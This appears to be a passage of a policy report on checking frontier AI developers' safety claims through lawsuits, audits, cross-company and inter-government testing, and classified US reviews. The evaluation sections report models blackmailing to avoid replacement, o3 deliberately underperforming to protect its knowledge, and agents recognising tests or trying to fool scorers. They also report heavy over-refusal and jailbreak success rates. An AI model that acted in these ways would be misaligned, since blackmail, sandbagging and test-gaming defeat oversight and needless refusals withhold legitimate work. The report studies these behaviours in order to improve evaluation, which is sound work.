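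The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company, partly because the order "unduly burdens" innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. A broken safety promise would fall into the second category, though the FTC's existing cases concern claims about a product's abilities, whereas the accord concerns how a company is run.

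The day after the signing, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The investigation had reportedly been under way for months, so the accord can't have prompted it. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

Cato has doubts about the theory it puts forward. Nobody knows whether a favourable audit would protect a company from prosecution, or what sanctions the government could impose. Cato worries that this gives the executive branch wide latitude to punish companies it dislikes. Also, a developer that never signed the accord would not break a promise by ignoring it.

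Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalizes them when their conduct doesn't match their words. Zhu found that developers were already weakening their commitments far more often than strengthening them. Regular prosecutions for broken promises would add to this incentive unless a law also set a minimum that every company had to promise.

### California's suit against OpenAI

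On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Bonta alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The suit makes two claims under general laws that predate frontier AI. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, in part by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. This is the state counterpart of the argument about the FTC. The second is that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. A company couldn't avoid the nuisance claim by promising less, because the claim doesn't depend on any promise.

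California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. The two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000 if it counted one for each of the 80 incidents in which OpenAI says it lost control of agents, or $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users.

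OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the steps it had taken since July, including strengthening safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

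The suit's great strength as a form of verification is that California can compel OpenAI to produce documents and its staff to testify under oath, whereas the three researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had to request data from the company. But a court examines harm only after it has happened, and a case may take years. The figure of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI itself. If the state wins largely on the company's own disclosures, other developers may decide to record and report less. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for not reporting, would reduce that temptation.

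### One developer under all three sets of rules

Larkfield, an imaginary developer, earns $4 billion a year and trains each of its models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It sells them in Germany and Illinois, and has signed both the EU code and the White House accord.

| | EU code and AI Act | Illinois' SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Each model with systemic risk, with two exceptions | Compliance with the Act and with Larkfield's own framework | Whether Larkfield's controls work as intended |
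| When | Around each release | Every year from 2028 | Not specified |
| Who chooses the checker | Larkfield, though the AI Office can appoint its own experts | Larkfield, within limits on financial ties | Larkfield |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office, and the public in summary | State officials and the public, both with redactions | A committee of Larkfield's board |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $120 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |

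In 2028 Larkfield could hire one firm for both the Illinois audit and the outside assessment under the accord. The Illinois auditor already has to examine the company's internal controls. The firm would also need to test how well the monitoring of AI agents works in practice, since a company can follow its written monitoring procedure perfectly while the monitor misses half of what the agents do. Larkfield's board committee could then receive the unredacted report.

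An Illinois audit report would not satisfy the EU code, which calls for tests of each model's dangerous capabilities by people who know, for example, how someone would make a pathogen. An accounting firm with a few AI specialists might carry out a competent Illinois audit but be unable to run those tests. An EU report is more likely to help with an Illinois audit. If Larkfield's framework requires outside testing before each release, the evaluators' EU report is good evidence for the Illinois auditor that the company kept that commitment.

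Complying with the California and New York laws as well would add little work for Larkfield. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Larkfield could publish one framework for all three, so the Illinois auditor would in effect be checking the same document that readers in California and New York would otherwise have to take on trust.

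Suppose Larkfield skips a test that its framework requires and releases the model anyway. The Illinois auditor should report the deviation, but possibly a year after the release, and the fine for a first violation would be at most 0.025% of Larkfield's revenue. The AI Office could act much sooner, because it should have received the model report by the release date, and it could restrict or withdraw the model. The board committee could order the test, but people outside the company might not hear about it.

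The three sets of rules also differ on what counts as an adequate audit. Illinois asks for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standard yet exists for auditing frontier AI safety. The accord leaves the companies to settle standards in meetings. Larkfield could truthfully tell customers in Chicago that it had passed its Illinois audit even if its European evaluators considered its safeguards inadequate. A competitor in China checking whether Larkfield was keeping a shared promise would learn more from the Illinois report than from the accord, but Larkfield would have redacted that report.

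### When the company picks and pays its auditor

In all three cases, the company normally chooses its own checker and can pay it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the American energy company Enron as a warning. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The paper adds that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards management even where nobody commits fraud.

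Something similar could happen in AI. NPR reports that in September Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that already had a separate deal to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. The companies' press releases didn't mention the potential conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that Accenture's evaluators have been lenient, but Accenture earns more if customers trust Anthropic's products.

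Illinois bans some conflicts of interest between developers and auditors. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but the Act's definitions leave unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest. If it doesn't, the rules might have allowed Arthur Andersen to audit Enron while also working as its consultant. Even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

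A company's choice of auditor can distort results even when every auditor is honest. Suppose Larkfield has a serious failing, and any one auditor would have an 80% chance of reporting it. If Larkfield asks three auditors how they would judge it and hires the most lenient, the report will include the failing only if all three would object to it. If their judgements are independent, the chance of that is 0.8³, or about 51%. With five auditors it falls to about 33%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms and rules against shopping for a lenient auditor. These would help, but a company can often guess an auditor's views from its earlier reports.

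Accreditation would set a minimum standard for auditors: a recognised body would certify their skills, security and independence, and could withdraw the certificate. Brundage and colleagues suggest different grades and specialities, since an expert in biological risk may know little about data-centre security. Accreditation would exclude incompetent auditors, but a company could still choose the most sympathetic of those that qualify. Requirements that are too strict could also leave only a few large firms that already do other work for the developers.

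Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors so that companies don't choose their own. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would be about $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. The fund would rotate the assessors after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

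This would stop Larkfield from shopping for an assessor, because Larkfield would no longer choose one, but assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole for money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, and contributors who disliked the results could threaten to stop paying. A levy set by law would be safer. Illinois already has a limited version. The Act lets the state charge large developers for the cost of administering it, but that money pays for officials, not auditors.

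An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the firms that audit AI developers. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version could set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and revoke the accreditation of firms that did poor work. An auditor tempted to overlook Larkfield's failing would know that an inspector might read the working papers a year later. To work across borders, such a body would need either foreign members or recognition by foreign governments.

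The pooled fund is the remedy that most directly addresses what went wrong at Enron, and oversight of auditors would probably do the most to keep standards from slipping once audits become routine. Neither depends on the other, and a legislature could introduce accreditation first while the number of auditors grows.

### Federal law

The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Cato, some proposals in Congress would similarly have independent verifiers audit internal safety measures. A federal law along these lines could settle who may audit, against what standard, and what happens to a company that fails, all of which the accord leaves open.

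The main dispute is over how much control the government should have over auditors. Cato likes the accord partly because companies can choose auditors the government has not licensed, which avoids the delays and rigid rules Cato expects from licensing. But companies that choose their own auditors can pick lenient ones, a risk illustrated by the conflict of interest at Enron. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because companies now "have all the bargaining power".

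Another objection, raised by Cato, is that smaller companies had no part in drafting the accord, although its terms could become the standard that courts apply to everyone. A federal law based on the accord could have the same fault. A board committee and an outside auditor cost a company like Google very little, but could be a burden for a new competitor. Illinois' revenue threshold is one solution, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

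Federal law could also weaken the checks already written into law. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, and Congress has the power to override those laws. If Congress did so before 2028 without creating a federal audit duty, the Illinois audit requirement would end before any company had been audited under it. American developers that sell in Europe would still answer to the AI Office, and the outside checks with the most legal force would then be European.

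## Safety tests shared between companies and between governments

Without a common audit standard, two auditors could examine the same company and produce results that nobody can compare. Shared tests are a narrower way to get comparable evidence. In a shared test, one developer runs its own tests on a rival's model, or several governments run the same test on the same model. These tests show only how a model behaves, but they require much less access than an audit, and testing an open-weight model requires no permission.

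### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

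Both companies ran their tests through the other's public developer API, and each relaxed some of its outer safety filters so that they wouldn't block the other's tests. OpenAI used 13 scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, that give a model a reason to scheme. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool and then finds that using it would give a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and counted how often the model misbehaved. Anthropic used an AI agent built on Claude to play users and invent unusual situations. Claude also graded the conversations, and Anthropic averaged the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

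The exchange meets one important condition for verification, because the company being tested chose neither the questions nor the grading. The findings were also unflattering enough to be credible. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied when simulated users asked for things such as recipes for improvised bombs, and a simple, direct request was usually enough. Anthropic judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, though o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

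The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's two tests of factual accuracy, which required models to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 answered far more questions, and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. On one of the tests, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so which developer looks safer depends on how much a reader minds refusals.

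Other numbers are harder to compare. In Anthropic's best-known scenario, a model can avoid replacement by blackmailing someone. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had changed the scenario to make it work with these two models, so the figures can't be compared with those for Claude. Anthropic had also built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar to them.

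In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden answers), the Claude models scored slightly worse than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the supposed failures and concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the gap. The grader tended to recognise a blunt refusal but to mark a tactful redirection as a failure, so the scores alone would have been misleading about a competitor's models.

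Each company had also written many of its tests with its own models' weaknesses in mind. OpenAI developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic designed the blackmail scenario around known faults in Claude. A rival's model may do well on such a test only because nobody has looked for its weaknesses.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their most sensitive material out of the exchange. Anthropic could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning text, although OpenAI could quote long passages of Opus 4's reasoning. The exchange covered only released models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Neither company examined the other's training data or its internal use of AI agents. Neither could prove that the model it tested was the one customers were using; such proof would require secure hardware and cryptography.

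Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and each side has to learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would scale better. Publishing them would also let a developer or government in any country run the same tests without negotiating with a competitor.

### One model, three governments, different scores

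Governments had begun sharing tests a year earlier, in November 2024, when the US and UK AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level tasks in one set of cyber tests. Jailbreaks got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic had given the institutes access under a voluntary agreement, and the evaluation covered only that one company's model.

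The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched the same month, set out to learn whether different governments would get the same result from the same test. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. For a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores for school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0):

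| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, score out of 100 | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, asking the model to reason step by step |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than six points, although all three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and read the transcripts together. The differences came from the software's limits on answer length and the way it extracted the final number from the model's text. Once they fixed both, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

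The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, although each institute reported a margin of error of less than half a point. Those margins account only for chance, so one government's score could have a narrow margin and still be far from another government's equally careful result.

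If the US and Chinese governments disputed a model's score, they might need to exchange code and transcripts to find out why their results differed. That was easy for three friendly governments testing a public model on school mathematics, but it would be much harder if the transcripts described how to attack a power grid.

### Languages and automatic graders

The Network's second exercise, in 2025, tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. People who knew each language judged the answers. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English, except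 on privacy, where the English ones were weaker. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreak prompts were acceptable.

Translation can change what a prompt tests. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal. A model can also pass a test because it doesn't understand the prompt. OpenAI noticed that the Claude models resisted some attacks translated into rarely used languages, apparently for this reason.

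The exercise also compared an automatic grader, a language model, with the human judges. They disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In most of these disagreements, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

The third exercise, also in 2025, moved on to AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports results for fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. The average pass rate was about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Two automatic graders' verdicts differed from human judgments in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and language. The graders were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human judges.

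About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out, not because it behaved dangerously. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a separate set of hacking tests in which agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI warned that these faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce per attempt made almost no difference, and greater randomness in the output lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's.

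None of these exercises checked whether a company had kept a promise. The Network considered the scores less important than the methods and did not disclose which model got which score, even for Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone may test and discuss. A buyer choosing between those two would learn that one was noticeably safer, but not which one. But the prompts for the second exercise are public, so the buyer could rerun that test.

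### Who runs the models

Members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published records of all three exercises and finds that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated others into Kiswahili and annotated the results, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

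This division of labour matters less among allies than it would between rivals. A country that only annotates transcripts has to trust that they are complete and came from the right model. Australia and Japan had a stronger check in the second exercise, because they reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead part of the work and be free to publish separately. A Chinese institute would probably want at least those terms before it endorsed a joint result.

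The Network has since shifted further towards measurement itself. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The US helped lead the pilot and remains a member, but it is not listed as a participant in the second and third exercises. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said CAISI would use the Network's discussions to advocate for both American interests and good measurement.

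Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and released their first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators always to grade different models by the same criteria, and to check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. It is more flexible about prompts, which may need to differ between models if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a poor prompt hides ability.

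This advice would have prevented much of the confusion in the pilot. But the guidance mainly covers automated capability tests. It leaves out jailbreak tests, agent performance tests and tests of what a model tends to do when it has a choice, which make up most of what OpenAI and Anthropic tested in each other's models. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

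### Testing Chinese models without permission

In September 2025, CAISI tested several DeepSeek models without needing the company's consent, because their weights are public. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The U.S. government has an interest in making Chinese products look bad, but anyone who doubts the result can download the same weights and test them.

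Independent groups test Chinese models too. METR measured the capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in autumn 2025. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). These results cover the model weights but not any filters that a company adds to its own app.

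In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses and to be more open about safety. An outsider can test whether a published model resists attack, but cannot check whether the company ran such tests before release.

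The World Internet Conference report, to which staff of several of these companies contributed, goes further than those commitments. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option to shut a system down. It also recommends that countries coordinate their tests so that the evidence is comparable and open to review, which is close to the Network's aim.

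China can also pursue such cooperation through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and which was founded in July 2026. If the organisation and the Network each developed their own tests, developers could end up with two sets of scores that don't match. One institute from each side could start by running the same published weights with the same prompts and graders, then comparing transcripts as the three institutes did in 2024. This would cost little and wouldn't require either side to reveal a company's secrets.

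### What a hacking score can show

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. To limit misuse, the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot said this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

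Outsiders can check the 81% figure by running the published weights on the same tasks, but they would also need Moonshot's settings. This is because changing only the instructions moved Llama's reading score by 9.4 points in the Network's pilot, almost as much as the 9.5 points Moonshot attributes to its training data.

They also need enough tasks. Any test is a sample of the tasks it could have included, and a model may be lucky or unlucky in the selection. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. For the difference between two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂, each based on *n* separate tasks, it is

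√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*).

With 200 tasks per model, the standard error of the difference between 90.5% and 81% is about 3.5 percentage points. The 9.5-point gap is then about 2.7 standard errors, and two equally able models would have a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. With 50 tasks per model, the standard error is 6.9 points and the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Equally able models would have a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the test would leave it unclear whether the models differ in ability. Statisticians usually look for a gap of about two standard errors, which here takes a little over 100 tasks per model.

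The formula treats the tasks as independent, but twenty versions of one puzzle provide much less information than twenty different puzzles. Giving both models the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise. Running each task several times reduces the effect of chance in single attempts but doesn't broaden the selection of tasks.

Sampling error also limits the Network's results. Seah and colleagues had 156 tasks per model and language. At a pass rate of around 46%, the same formula gives a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points for the difference between two languages, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. They were right to put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact percentages.

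Even a very large test could not confirm why Kimi's score fell. Outsiders don't have the version that scored 90.5%, which was trained with the cyberattack material, and published weights don't come with a list of what the developer left out of the training data. The model might instead score lower because Moonshot trained it to refuse some hacking requests. A tester could partly check this by retraining the published model to stop refusing and running the test again. If the score returned to about 90%, the model had probably kept the skill. If it stayed near 81%, Moonshot's explanation would be more plausible, but a shorter or different training run could have had the same effect.

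An auditor would need to see both versions and their training records to determine the cause. Someone worried about cyberattacks may care more about the score itself, which more than doubled from the previous model even with the material removed. Because the weights are public, an attacker could also train the model on that material.

### Models that recognise a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. That assumption has become weaker as models have got better at noticing when someone is testing them. In the English part of the Network's third exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases in which one model seemed aware of being in a simulation, and five in which the other did. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, then described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations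 responsibly. Some of the clues came from unrealistic tools, but this agent seems to have recognised the simulation without them.

These counts include only cases where the agent stated its suspicion, so the true number may be higher. Newer models pay closer attention to how testers grade them. For example, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to fool the scorer.

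Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave better than usual to appear safe, or it may do harm it would otherwise avoid because it treats the situation as unreal, as the agent with the false identity perhaps did. A model may also hide its ability. One of OpenAI's scenarios implied that a high score would cause o3's developers to remove some of its knowledge, and o3 planned to answer some questions wrongly to keep its score at 50%.

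A larger sample does not correct this kind of bias. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of real situations, but recognises 80% of test situations and always behaves well in those. The test would then show harm in only 2% of cases. Using 10,000 tasks instead of 200 would make the tester more confident in the 2% figure, which would still be wrong.

Making tests more realistic helps keep models from recognising them. For example, Seah and colleagues recommend that a simulated version of a well-known website accept the same commands as the real one. Testers can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They can read all of the reasoning of an open-weight model, which Anthropic could not do with o3, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

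A model may also score higher on questions that were in its training data than it would on new ones. The Network's guidance suggests keeping the questions or answers private to reduce this risk. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute would publish a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as successful jailbreaks or questions about biological weapons. Both precautions make the test more trustworthy for the government that runs it, but they also make it harder for other governments to repeat.

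## Secret government testing in the United States

Since June 2026, the United States has kept secret much more of its AI testing than the test questions. An executive order put the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency for code-breaking and electronic surveillance, in charge of deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need a government review. The test used to decide this is classified, and the White House has withheld the rules for the review.

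### CAISI's agreements since 2024

Before the order, the government got access to unreleased models by agreement. In August 2024 CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the full text of the agreements was not public and that the announcement mentioned no consequences for a company that ignored the results. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

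On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so testers can measure what a model could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

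That same month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

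CAISI still published some work. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. Neither document included results for an American developer's model.

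CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and the next director resigned in July. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and officials had recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

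### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

A classified benchmarking process measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results.

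The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Some press reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

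Hacking ability is the only test for coverage that the order mentions. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it. The order also says it does not authorise mandatory licences or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

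Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used other powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators recount the episode in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Commerce cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Commerce allowed a set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

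CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the evaluation had little influence on the decision. If so, even someone who had seen CAISI's results could not have learned from them why the government acted.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Many observers had expected to read the framework, because the order classifies only the benchmarking process. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the government would not necessarily broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

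The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so what the public knows about it comes mostly from the memories of people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported these details:

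- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework defines neither term clearly.
- During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it, and logs everyone who does.
- Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to release.

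The last detail helps ensure that the government tests the model customers will use. Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend. Anyone can test them after release, but a developer can't recall published weights, so a review before release would be more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones.

The final text also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making one.

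The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the government's records and got 132 pages in September. Almost everything in them was redacted, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

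### Double secrecy

One advantage of classified tests is that, like other private tests, they are hard to rehearse for or to train a model on. Secrecy also keeps the questions from attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a detailed benchmark for offensive hacking could show criminals how to evaluate and improve their own systems. In tests about nuclear weapons, a tester needs secret knowledge just to recognise a dangerous answer.

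Secret testing is difficult because each side lacks information it needs from the other. The agency may not reveal what it tests for, and the company will not reveal how its model works.

Suppose the NSA gives a model a hundred hacking tasks and it completes twenty. The developer's engineers may know instructions and tools that would raise the score to forty, but they can't suggest them without seeing the tasks. The NSA could ask how the developer trained the model, but companies prefer not to answer such questions. The NSA may therefore underestimate the model without either side noticing.

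If the developer hears only that its model is too dangerous, it doesn't know which ability or safeguard to fix. It could employ people with security clearances to read the details, but they couldn't share them with colleagues who lack clearances. The easiest response is to make the model refuse anything that looks like hacking, which also blocks defenders. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to investigate the July attack with a Chinese model because American ones refused too much of the work.

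Signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Without clearances, these and other auditors could not read the details either.

### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic to test whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

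After a year of testing, the two sides built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in 2025, explains how they did this without revealing their secrets.

| | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it kept secret | Classified information about nuclear weapons | Its users' conversations |
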